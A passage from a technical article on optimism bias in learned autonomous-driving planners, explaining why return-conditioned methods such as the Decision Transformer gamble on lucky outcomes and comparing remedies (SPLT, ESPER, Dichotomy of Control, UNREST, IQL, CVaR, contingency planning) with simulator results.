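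The Trajectory Transformer makes the same choice even if its model assigns the right probabilities to all four outcomes, because the highest-scoring sequence is the one in which the gamble succeeds. In effect, its beam search computes $\max_a \max_{s'} R$, where $s'$ is the state that follows, although the planner chooses only $a$. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct rule, which is to maximise over actions and average over whatever the planner does not control. In the paper's example, one action has a 1% chance of a return of 100 and the other always returns 10. Setting a target return of 100 selects the first action, even though its average return is only 1.

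A wider search makes the problem worse. Suppose one predicted future in ten shows the oncoming driver giving way. A search that samples eight futures for a turn has a 57% chance of including at least one of these, and a search that samples 256 is practically certain to. (A model can also be too optimistic in its predictions, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found for one that kept a pedestrian dummy at a constant distance while the car drove towards it.)

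The factor $p(a \mid s)$ gives more weight to actions the recorded drivers took more often. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but drivers choose it in only 10% of cases, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and drivers choose it in the other 90%. Multiplying each action's success rate by how often drivers choose it gives 0.09 for both, so a planner conditioned on success picks each action half the time. Yang and colleagues trained planners on 1,000 samples of this problem and found the same even split at every setting they tried.

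That planner succeeds 50% of the time, far below the possible 90% but well above the recorded drivers' 18%. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating the successful runs never lowers the success rate, provided that success is a yes-or-no outcome and the network learns the conditional probabilities exactly. The gain may be tiny, however. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the rate rises from 50% to 50.005%.

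This guarantee covers only the outcome that training defined as success. Russo warns that a common shortcut, counting a run as successful if its return exceeds some threshold, can pull the planner away from the true objective. In the two-action example, the recorded drivers average a return of 2.5, and a planner with a target of 10 averages 0, which is worse than copying them. If success meant any positive return, the planner would take the safe action two times in three and average 3.3. Anyone assessing a planner should therefore find out what counted as success in training, because "arrived without a crash" is a much safer condition than "covered 80 metres in ten seconds".

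### Predictors that treat the plan as common knowledge

A planner can have the same fault without a target return. Some planners use a predictor that forecasts how others will move given the ego vehicle's planned trajectory. In recordings, a driver often accelerates into a junction because the other car is already slowing down. A predictor trained on those recordings learns that acceleration goes with yielding, and the planner then treats acceleration as a way to make others yield, which confuses what statisticians call "seeing" and "doing".

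In *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (2022), Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 m/s and the ego vehicle at 5 m/s, so the ego vehicle would normally yield. Instead it accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. A forecast conditioned on this manoeuvre predicted that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. When Tang and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre itself, the human driver did not always yield, and those who did started braking much later than forecast. The forecast assumes the driver knows the ego vehicle's plan in advance, but a real driver can react only to what the car has already done.

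### Which targets a planner can reach reliably

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove a theorem about which targets are safe to ask for. Let $\tau$ be a recorded trajectory, $I(\tau)$ some quantity computed from it, such as its return, and $z$ the target value of that quantity. A planner conditioned on $z$ achieves it in every run if and only if, at every step $t$,

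$$p_D(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p_D(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

where $p_D$ stands for probabilities in the recorded data. In words, conditioning on the target must leave the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. If other road users behave the same way in the recordings that hit the target as they do in all recordings with the same history, the planner can reach that target reliably. If they behave better in the successful recordings, part of the result came from them, and the planner can't reproduce that part.

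The theorem holds because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and transitions. Training copies the action probabilities from the successful recordings. If the transition probabilities also match, so does the product, and new runs follow the same distribution as the successful recordings. The proof assumes that the target occurs in the data, that the network has learned the probabilities exactly, and that it uses the full history. Paster and colleagues added the last condition after Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier version.

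The two-action gamble fails this test because the good state follows the gamble half the time across all recordings, but every time in recordings with a return of 10.

A team can make the same comparison on its own recordings before it trains a planner. Suppose oncoming drivers slowed down in 70% of recorded turns into gaps of a certain length, but in 98% of the turns that met the intended target. The 28-point difference shows how strongly the target would select for turns in which the oncoming driver happened to slow down. The comparison works only if the recordings contain enough drivers who did not slow down, which is another reason to count them.

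### Why more data does not help

Paster and colleagues use a gambling example with three actions, which the recorded player chooses equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third is also a gamble and never pays exactly 1.

Now set the target to 1, the best average return available. The safe action always meets it and the first gamble meets it half the time, so two-thirds of the successful recordings contain the safe action and one-third contain the gamble. A planner that imitates them averages

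$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

It loses money even though it could have met the target every time. More recordings would only make the one-third estimate more precise. The data include the losing gambles, but conditioning on a return of 1 filters them out.

The experimental results match the arithmetic. After training on 100,000 steps of this game, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target, while a method that estimates the average value of each action scored a perfect 1. Paster and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The return-conditioned planner performed the same with 5% of the data as with all five million frames.

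Another of their tests uses the board game Connect Four, which is closer to traffic because the randomness comes from an opponent. The opponent plays perfectly except that one time in five it fails to block the rightmost column. In half the recorded games, the player stacks pieces in that column and hopes the opponent won't block it. This strategy wins often enough to put many victories in the data, much as pulling out in front of oncoming cars puts many quick turns in a driving log.

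Richer observations, such as the oncoming car's deceleration, reduce the role of luck, and the theorem then applies to the remaining uncertainty.

### When closing a gap is worth the risk

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car. It can close the gap and gain 20 points of progress, or hang back and gain nothing. If it closes the gap and the lead car brakes, the two collide, which costs 100 points. With a probability $q$ that the lead car brakes, the average result of closing the gap is

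$$20(1-q) - 100q = 20 - 120q$$

The expected return from closing the gap is negative once $q$, the probability that the lead car does not keep going, exceeds one in six. A best-case planner scores this action at 20 for any $q$ below 1, because the lead car keeps going in the best possible future. A Decision Transformer with a target return of 20 also closes the gap, because no other action ever earned 20.

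Raising the crash penalty doesn't fix a planner that scores each action by its best possible outcome. Even with a penalty of 10,000, the best outcome of closing the gap contains no crash and still scores 20, so the planner closes the gap. For a planner that averages over outcomes, the same penalty moves the break-even point to about one in 500. A planner that considers only the worst case has the opposite fault, and hangs back even if the lead car brakes once in a million times.

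### The braking-car experiment

Villaflor and colleagues simulated nearly this choice. The ego vehicle follows a lead car along a straight line for ten seconds. In half the trials, the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment, stops just before the 70-metre mark and then continues. In the other half, it immediately speeds up to the maximum of 10 m/s and holds that speed. The ego vehicle observes both cars' positions and speeds but can't tell in advance whether the lead car will brake.

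The ego vehicle starts at 7.5 to 10 m/s, with the lead car 10 to 20 metres ahead at the same speed. The ego vehicle can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s and must leave room before there is any sign that it will have to stop. The reward is the distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash, which ends the run.

The training data were about 100,000 steps of driving generated by a standard car-following formula, with settings from cautious to aggressive. Some of the aggressive settings led to crashes. Villaflor and colleagues trained each planner three times from different random seeds and tested each copy in 100 trials.

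| Planner | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, target = maximum return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target = average return of the best recorded controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
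| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions | 68.9 | 100% |
| SPLT, worst-case search | 78.5 | 100% |
| SPLT, best-case search | 46.6 | 69% |
| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

When its target was the maximum return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. A run at nearly full speed scores about 99 and the average was 28.5, so the crashes scored about −42 each, which means they happened roughly 58 metres down the road.

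Lower targets stopped the crashes but made the car slower. When the target was the best controller's average, the planner did not take full advantage of the trials in which the lead car sped up. The hand-tuned target, 0.86 of the maximum, did better, but Villaflor and colleagues chose it by trying twelve values in the test environment itself, and they call it quite arbitrary. In two later sets of tests, in the driving simulator CARLA, the best values were 0.6 and 0.5 of the maximum. A target that is safe in one setting may therefore be too high in another, and tuning it on a public road would involve real crashes.

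The Trajectory Transformer's default search discards unlikely continuations, which kept it close to plain imitation. When Villaflor and colleagues loosened that filter, the planner sometimes chose a predicted future in which both cars continue at full speed. It crashed in 8.3% of trials, or about one in six of those in which the lead car braked. Its average return still rose from 58.8 to 67.3, so a developer who compared only average returns would have chosen the looser search despite its crashes.

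The clearest evidence that the choice rule is to blame comes from SPLT, the remedy Villaflor and colleagues propose. It predicts several possible responses from the lead car and normally plans for the worst of them. When they made it plan for the best response instead, it crashed in 31% of trials, up from none.

Lead cars brake hard unrealistically often in the experiment, and the effect is harder to see in ordinary driving. On CARLA routes in a town the planners had not trained in, plain imitation succeeded on 95.3% of runs, the Decision Transformer with the maximum target on 92.0% and the Trajectory Transformer on 89.0%. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism bias caused the lower scores, but the Decision Transformer's results varied by about seven percentage points between seeds, and on a harder set of routes it had fewer collisions per kilometre than imitation did. An overall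 score also depends on a planner's other strengths and weaknesses, so a test for optimism has to isolate its effect.

### A test procedure

The test needs a closed-loop simulator, or a track with a remotely controlled second car. An open-loop test is unsuitable because the road users in a recording respond to the recorded driver, not the planner. For example, *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports that an optimistic assumption about the other vehicle had an advantage of 0.04 metres in an open-loop comparison, but the advantage vanished once both vehicles had to act on their assumptions.

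The tester picks one event that the planner cannot control, such as a lead car braking or an oncoming driver keeping their speed, and runs each starting situation with and without it. Apart from any randomness in the planner, the ego vehicle should drive identically in both runs until the event begins. If it doesn't, the planner is getting information from the simulator that it won't have on the road.

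**One test compares predicted and achieved return.** Yang and colleagues call a planner consistent if the return it predicts equals the return it achieves on average. A Decision Transformer's predicted return is its target return, and a search-based planner's is the return it predicts for the sequence it chooses. A pure imitation planner predicts no return, so only the split by event applies to it. In the braking-car experiment, the maximum target was close to 100 and the achieved return was 28.5. Results this scattered need a few hundred runs, since an average over 30 would have a standard error of about 13 points.

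Comparing predicted and achieved scores is not enough to show whether a planner is optimistic. If the lead car had braked in one trial in 1,000, the same planner would have averaged almost 99 and appeared to match its prediction. A shortfall can also have other causes. The Decision Transformer whose target was the best controller's average, about 79, never crashed but achieved only 68.9 because it drove too slowly.

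Splitting the results by the event being tested can reveal failures that an overall success rate hides. The Decision Transformer with the maximum target succeeds in 50% of runs overall, but in 100% of those where the lead car speeds up and 0% of those where it brakes. These two rates don't depend on how often the lead car brakes, so the tester can make braking common in the test and apply its real frequency later. The number of runs with the event also limits what a perfect score can prove. In the braking-car experiment, each planner faced about 150 braking trials, and zero crashes in 150 trials is compatible with a crash rate of up to 2%.

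The tester repeats the runs with target returns from about half the maximum up to the maximum, and with searches from narrow to wide, then plots the crash rate in runs where the event occurs. If the crash rate rises with the target return, the planner is optimistic, and the plot shows how close the intended setting is to the settings where crashes begin. Some runs should begin with a delay, because the vehicle must then drive faster to reach the same target.

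A planner can do badly at high target scores for reasons other than optimism about other road users. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving planner that generates trajectories conditioned on high scores for safety, progress and comfort. In early versions, raising the target score made the driving worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to geometry, not luck. They say the highest-scoring trajectories run close to safety limits, and a network that smooths over those limits will sometimes produce trajectories that cross them. They largely fixed the problem by telling the network when during a trajectory a safety limit is violated, and by adding a little noise to the progress and overall scores in training. Their benchmark replays recorded traffic that doesn't react to the ego vehicle, so it can't show how the planner would perform if other drivers responded differently.

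Taken together, the measurements usually point to one explanation:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Return below the promise, crashes only when the event occurs | Optimism about the event |
| Return below the promise, no crashes, slow even without the event | Over-caution, or a target outside the range of the training data |
| Crashes with and without the event | Another fault, such as trajectories too close to a safety limit |
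| Return matches the promise, but the planner accepts gaps that are too short | Optimism hidden by cooperative test traffic |

If the planner uses a predictor that takes the planner's own plan as an input, a test by Tang and colleagues can check, using only recordings, whether the forecasts depend on manoeuvres that haven't happened yet. The test splits the ego vehicle's next six seconds into three equal parts and measures how much each part contributes to the forecast of other road users' movements over the first two seconds. It measures this with the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. Road users can't react to a manoeuvre before it happens, so the two later parts should contribute nothing.

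In tests on real driving data with Trajectron++, a published predictor, each later part contributed about a third as much as the first. Blocking one input path removed the effect. But the flawed version, which predicts as if others know the plan, did better on one standard accuracy measure. It improved on a predictor that ignored the plan by 13.4%, against 4.8% for the corrected version. Anyone choosing a predictor by that measure alone would have picked the flawed one.

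The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. For turns across oncoming traffic, the rule can be the EU limit from the previous section, so that turning into a shorter gap counts as a failure even if the oncoming driver brakes in time to avoid a crash.

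## Choosing a training and search method that allows for bad outcomes

A planner that fails these tests needs a new rule for choosing actions, because more recordings or a heavier crash penalty will not fix the old one. Some researchers have changed the search to include bad outcomes. Others have changed the training labels so that an action no longer gets credit for a lucky outcome. An older family of methods avoids the problem by learning the average result of each action.

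### SPLT: planning for the worst imagined response

SPLT, which Villaflor and colleagues tested on the braking car, uses two networks where the Trajectory Transformer uses one. A policy model predicts the ego vehicle's next action, and a world model predicts the next state, the reward and the future return. Having separate models lets the planner search for its own best behaviour while assuming the worst case for how everyone else behaves.

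Each model takes a latent variable as an extra input. This is a short code for something that the recording does not state outright. The ego vehicle's code might stand for following closely or keeping a distance, and the world's code for whether an oncoming driver turns or goes straight. Nobody labels these codes by hand. During training, an encoder reads a whole recorded stretch, including how it ended, and compresses it into a code $z$. A decoder must then reproduce the recording step by step from the code and the history so far. For the world model, training maximises

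$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(s_{t+k+1}, r_{t+k}, R_{t+k+1} \mid \tau_t^k, z)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by a small $\beta$, pushes the encoder to use all the codes about equally often. The policy model has the same objective, with actions in place of states and rewards.

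Each code is a few binary digits long and stays fixed for the whole imagined future. Four digits for each model give 16 behaviours and 16 responses, which combine into 256 futures that a graphics card can process in one batch. The CARLA runs used four behaviours and eight responses, giving 32 futures. If the codes could change at every step, the number of futures would grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

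While driving, the planner fills in a table of predicted returns $\hat R_{ij}$, with one row for each behaviour $i$ and one column for each response $j$. It then picks

$$\max_i \min_j \hat R_{ij}$$

and executes the first action of that future before starting again. The Trajectory Transformer's search, by contrast, looks for the highest number anywhere in such a table. The behaviours in SPLT's rows also react to what they meet, so a careful follower brakes in the column where the lead car brakes and speeds up in the others. This is how SPLT nearly matched the best recorded controller in the braking-car experiment.

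However, the minimum does not account for probability. A response that occurs once in ten thousand recordings counts as much as the usual one if it has its own code. With only eight codes, it may not have one, and then the search leaves it out entirely. The search also looks only five steps ahead explicitly, which is one second on one CARLA benchmark and half a second on the other. Beyond that, SPLT uses the model's estimate of the remaining return, which is an average over the recordings that share a code, not a worst case.

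Yang and colleagues also object that the codes still contain luck that the policy can't reproduce. The encoder for the ego vehicle's behaviour takes the other cars' actions as input, so a code for "drive on quickly" may partly mean "the lead car did not brake". The search reduces this problem by testing each behaviour against every response.

### ESPER and Dichotomy of Control: taking luck out of the label

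ESPER, by Paster and colleagues, keeps the Decision Transformer but replaces the target return it learns from. This change is based on their theorem that a planner can reliably reach a target only if the target does not depend on chance events in the environment.

Training has three phases. In the first, a network reads each recording $\tau$ and assigns it to a cluster $I(\tau)$, while a second network tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. The clustering network minimises

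$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau))$$

The first term rewards clusters that reveal what the ego vehicle did. The second penalises clusters that help the other network predict what happened next. In the second phase, ESPER computes the average return of each cluster, and in the third it trains an ordinary Decision Transformer with that average as the label.

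Suppose drivers turned into a certain short gap 100 times. In 95 cases the oncoming driver slowed down and the turn earned 20 points. In the other five the cars collided and the turn earned −100. ESPER should put all 100 turns in one cluster, since the ego vehicle did the same thing each time, and label each of them with the average, 14. If waiting for the next gap always earns 16, waiting has the highest label. A Decision Transformer trained on the raw returns would turn, because the turns without a collision would have the highest label, 20.

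In the simplified 2048 game, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the return-conditioned planner and 70% for conservative Q-learning, a value-based method. In Connect Four, ESPER averaged 0.99 out of 1. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and that the training of its two competing networks is sensitive to the settings used. Yang and colleagues add that two very different behaviours can have the same average return. A planner conditioned on average return learns a blend of the two, which may be worse than either.

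Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, avoids this by conditioning on a learned code $z$ for the next 20 steps instead of on a return. The code must satisfy two constraints at every step:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another. The constraints require that, given the history and the current action, the code carries no further information about the reward or the next state. The code can still describe what the ego vehicle goes on to do. At run time the planner samples many codes, estimates the average return $V(z)$ of each, and follows the code with the highest estimate.

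Yang and colleagues prove that $V(z)$ then equals the average return the planner achieves. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that training is perfect, and that the environment responds as it did in the recordings. In practice the constraints become a penalty in the training loss, so the code can still contain some information about luck. The advantage over the Decision Transformer also depended on the data. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the two did about equally well when the recordings came from a near-expert player, and Dichotomy of Control did better than the Decision Transformer as the recorded play got worse.

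The assumption about the environment is the hardest to defend in traffic. A recorded driver may have turned because the oncoming driver waved them through. If the planner's sensors miss the wave, the data will make turning in this state look nearly always safe, and averaging over all the recordings won't correct that. The same problem affects every method here that learns from human driving.

### UNREST: shortening the return

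SPLT, Dichotomy of Control and ESPER all have to model how the environment responds. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) consider this too difficult to do well in traffic, so their method, UNREST, predicts only returns.

It trains two networks to predict the distribution of the return still to come. One sees the history up to the last action, and the other also sees the state that followed. The difference between their predictions measures how much that transition mattered:

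$$u_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(R_t \mid \tau_{<t}, s_t)\,\|\,p(R_t \mid \tau_{<t})\big)$$

On an empty road, the next state adds almost no new information and $u_t$ is close to zero. $u_t$ rises as the car approaches a turn or a traffic light. Most values in the data are below 0.0001, and UNREST treats a step as uncertain if $u_t$ exceeds 3.

The software then cuts each recording at the uncertain steps. In a calm stretch, the label is the reward collected up to the next uncertain step and the number of steps it took. In an uncertain stretch, the label is blank, so the network learns to imitate the recorded driver. On the road, the software finds the five recorded states most similar to the current one and averages their uncertainty. If the average is high, it leaves the target blank. Otherwise, it sets the target to the 70th percentile of the return predicted over the next ten seconds.

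UNREST removes the target where other people's decisions matter most. As a result, at an unprotected turn the car is only as careful as the drivers it learned from. The 70th percentile is still a mildly optimistic target, which is harmless only if the lookup has recognised every uncertain state.

### Implicit Q-learning: averaging over what others do

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced a method, IQL, that uses no target return and no search. It learns two quantities. $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of the better actions that drivers took in that state. Training minimises two losses, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes as

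$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\kappa - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))|\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The squared error in the first loss makes $Q$ settle at the average over the next states $s'$, so a crash that follows one time in ten lowers it. In the second loss, a $\kappa$ above one half gives more weight to actions that are better than $V$. The method is therefore optimistic about the choice of action but takes an average over everything else.

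In the earlier example with two actions, $Q$ is 0 for the gamble and 5 for the safe action. With $\kappa = 0.7$ and both actions equally common, $V$ is 3.5. The planner then learns by imitation, weighting each recorded action by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\beta = 1$, the safe action gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the gamble's weight, so the planner takes it 99.3% of the time.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, conditioning on returns finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour and each return points to a single best action. Value-based methods need weaker assumptions, but they depend on the penalty that engineers assign to a crash and on recordings that include crashes.

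### Results in CARLA

Villaflor and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks in CARLA. For NoCrash, they trained the planners in one simulated town and tested each with 300 runs on 25 routes in another, in dense traffic. The second benchmark, Leaderboard, adds lane changes and motorways. For it, the planners learned from 1.2 million steps of driving by an autopilot with access to the simulator's internal data.

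| Planner | NoCrash success | NoCrash speed (m/s) | Leaderboard score | Route completed | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 2.71 | 68.5 | 94.6% | 1.9 |
| IQL | 99.0% | 2.84 | 66.5 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0% | 2.72 | 70.4 | 97.5% | 1.5 |
| Decision Transformer, maximum target | 92.0% | 2.72 | 63.4 | 96.2% | 1.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 2.67 | 55.7 | 66.2% | 3.2 |
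| Plain imitation | 95.3% | 2.51 | 51.7 | 95.3% | 4.6 |
| Recorded autopilot | 100% | 2.75 | 70.1 | 100% | 1.4 |

On NoCrash, SPLT succeeded in about three more runs out of 300 than plain imitation, and IQL was both safer and faster than SPLT. On the Leaderboard routes, the Decision Transformer came first, but Villaflor and colleagues had tuned its target in the test environment. SPLT's score varied by 3.9 points between training seeds and IQL's by 8.5, so the two-point difference between them is too small to show which is better. SPLT clearly improves on the Trajectory Transformer, whose search it was meant to correct, but these results don't show that it is better than learning average values.

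Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison using 30 hours of autopilot driving from four simulated towns. They varied how fast the other cars drove and how far their drivers could see, and hid both from the planner. In each cell below, the first figure is for a town in the training data and the second is for a new town. A higher infraction score means fewer violations.

| Planner | Driving score | Success (%) | Route completed (%) | Infraction score |
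|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNREST | 63.5 / 62.9 | 54.5 / 57.5 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 70.2 / 62.9 |
| SPLT | 57.8 / 56.4 | 30.1 / 39.5 | 36.7 / 48.2 | 73.9 / 70.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.3 / 54.8 | 45.9 / 52.0 | 78.4 / 77.0 | 63.6 / 56.0 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 56.9 / 54.4 | 49.9 / 54.0 | 79.2 / 84.0 | 60.3 / 51.5 |
| IQL | 55.9 / 52.2 | 50.2 / 44.2 | 77.2 / 68.8 | 68.4 / 62.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 / 47.6 | 48.0 / 46.4 | 82.6 / 81.8 | 57.4 / 47.3 |
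| ESPER | 54.8 / 51.2 | 48.5 / 53.3 | 77.3 / 84.7 | 56.2 / 46.9 |
| Recorded autopilot | 74.0 / 75.3 | 65.4 / 68.6 | 84.2 / 95.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |

UNREST has the best driving score of the learned planners in both towns. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control, which did very well in games, score about the same as a plain Decision Transformer in the familiar town and somewhat better in the new one. Li and colleagues suspect that these two methods did not train well on long, complex recordings.

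They also timed the planners on one graphics card. The Trajectory Transformer needed 256 milliseconds per decision, well over the usual 100. SPLT needed 9, UNREST 2.4 and the Decision Transformer 1.6.

### Why SPLT's route completion fell from 94.6% to 36.7%

SPLT has the best infraction score of the learned planners in Li and colleagues' table, partly because it stood still in many scenarios. They report that it completed only 36.7% of the route in the familiar town, whereas Villaflor and colleagues had measured 94.6%.

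Harder scenarios explain part of the difference. Even the autopilot's completion rate fell from 100% to 84.2%. IQL, the Decision Transformer and plain imitation lost between 14 and 23 percentage points, and SPLT lost 58. The Trajectory Transformer gained 12, so the change in scenarios did not affect all planners alike.

The max-min rule would work poorly in the traffic that Li and colleagues designed. If the ego vehicle can't tell aggressive drivers from cautious ones, the world model will probably learn a code for aggressive drivers, and the planner will then prepare for an aggressive driver at every encounter.

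The settings may also have contributed to the loss. Li and colleagues ran SPLT with the default settings from its published code, whereas Villaflor and colleagues had tuned them for each benchmark. Tuning SPLT again on the newer scenarios would show how much of the loss comes from the rule itself. Until then, the 36.7% result is good evidence that SPLT can become far too cautious, but we can infer little from it about how cautious a well-tuned version would be.

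The two papers' overall scores can't be compared directly because they use different scales. CARLA's official evaluator multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor of at most 1, so an average score can't exceed average completion. Li and colleagues give SPLT a driving score of 57.8 with 36.7% completion, so they must have calculated it differently. Driving scores alone would place SPLT above IQL without showing that its car mostly stood still.

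### Between the average and the worst case

Planners can also use a rule between the average and the minimum. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha$ at 100% it equals the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. For a return $R$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_c \Big\{ c - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - R,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

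The best $c$ is the value at risk, the threshold that separates the worst share from the rest. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026), which describes a controller for obstacle avoidance, applies the same definition to losses instead of returns.

The three rules can each choose a different action at the same junction. The bold figure is the highest in its column:

| Action | Possible returns | Average | CVaR, worst 10% | Worst case |
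|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 20 in 99% of cases, −100 in 1% | **18.8** | 8.0 | −100 |
| Edge forward, then turn | 15 in 99.9%, −100 in 0.1% | 14.9 | **13.9** | −100 |
| Wait for an empty road | 5 always | 5 | 5 | **5** |

In this example, a planner that maximises the average accepts one crash in a hundred turns because the crash penalty is too low. With a penalty of 1,000, it would edge forward as well. CVaR would then wait, by 5 points to 4.9, because the higher penalty and the focus on the tail both give more weight to the same rare crash. A team should therefore set the penalty and $\alpha$ together.

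Planners usually estimate CVaR from sampled futures, which can easily miss rare events. A crash that happens once in 1,000 turns has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) also points out that a planner that applies CVaR to each step separately may underestimate the risk of the whole trajectory when the costs of successive steps are strongly correlated. These costs are often strongly correlated in traffic, since an oncoming driver who is not braking now will probably not be braking a tenth of a second later.

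### Over-caution and the freezing robot

Roboticists call the extreme form of over-caution the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts the area each person might move into, and these areas grow the further ahead it predicts. Within a few seconds of predicted time, they cover every path, and the robot stops because no movement looks safe. A car waiting to join a busy road can get stuck in the same way.

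A worst-case search makes poor progress more likely but is not the only cause. Li and colleagues tried a version of UNREST that used a hand-written rule, such as the distance to a traffic light, to decide which states were uncertain. This version has no worst-case search, yet in the familiar town it reached an infraction score of 72.6 and completed 43.8% of the route, much like SPLT. CVaR does not guarantee progress either. *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that methods with a fixed risk level can become too conservative in dense, fast-changing traffic, so it adjusts the level while driving.

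*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) attributes much of the over-caution to planning with a single trajectory. If one fixed plan must be safe whether the oncoming car turns or goes straight, the ego vehicle usually has to stop, even though it will know in a second or two which the other car is doing.

### Contingency planning

A contingency planner takes this into account by planning a shared first part $a$ and a separate continuation $b_j$ for each possible future $j$. In its worst-case form, it replaces the single plan on the left with the branching plan on the right:

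$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \min_j R_j(a, b) \;\le\; \max_a\ \min_j\ \max_{b_j} R_j(a, b_j)$$

The right-hand side is never lower, because the car chooses each continuation after seeing which future it is in. This holds provided that in every future, including the bad ones, the car still has a continuation it can carry out.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction at 30 km/h, with 30 metres to the stop line. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes 11.6 metres, so it can hold its speed for another 2.2 seconds and still stop. Until then, holding speed is suitable whether or not an oncoming driver will yield. If perception takes half a second to recognise the other driver's intention, that driver has 1.7 seconds to show it.

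Choosing when to branch is the difficult part. If the plan branches too early, the car commits to one future while it is still unclear which will happen, and if it branches too late, the car misses gaps it could have used. The planner in the 2025 paper calculates the longest time the car can stay inside a safe corridor for every predicted future, and branches at the end of that time.

Contingency planning protects only against the futures the planner considers. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, most existing schemes do not explicitly assess what may be hidden from view, and running them in real time in dense traffic remains difficult.

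### Newer methods and tests on real vehicles

Diffusion planners and predictors suit these ideas because they can generate many trajectories from the same starting point. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) samples several futures for the surrounding traffic and penalises the CVaR of safety violations across them. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) scores each candidate trajectory by the clearance it leaves in the worst of the sampled futures, rather than in a single predicted one. Both methods in effect use SPLT's table but apply a milder rule than taking the minimum. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) guides a diffusion planner with an estimate of the whole distribution of returns.

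Other researchers fine-tune an existing planner with reinforcement learning. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to make up to two nearby vehicles drive in whatever way hurts the planner most, then freezes this adversary and trains the planner against it. The training signal is regret, which is how much worse the planner does than its original version under the same attack, so attacks that no planner could survive carry little weight. CVaR focuses training on the attacks with the most regret, and a further term keeps the planner close to its original behaviour in normal traffic.

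On the hard scenarios of nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs, the planner's score rose from 77.5 to 80.1 with replayed traffic. When Nie and colleagues replaced CVaR with the average, the score fell to 76.8, below the original 77.5, so training against attacks was not enough on its own. On a set of rare interactions, the planner's score rose from 34.9 to 40.7, but a rule-based planner reached 45.9. Among vehicles driven by an ordinary learned model, the planner's collision score improved from 89.2 to 93.4, but it drove more slowly, and its progress score dropped from 87.9 to 83.6.

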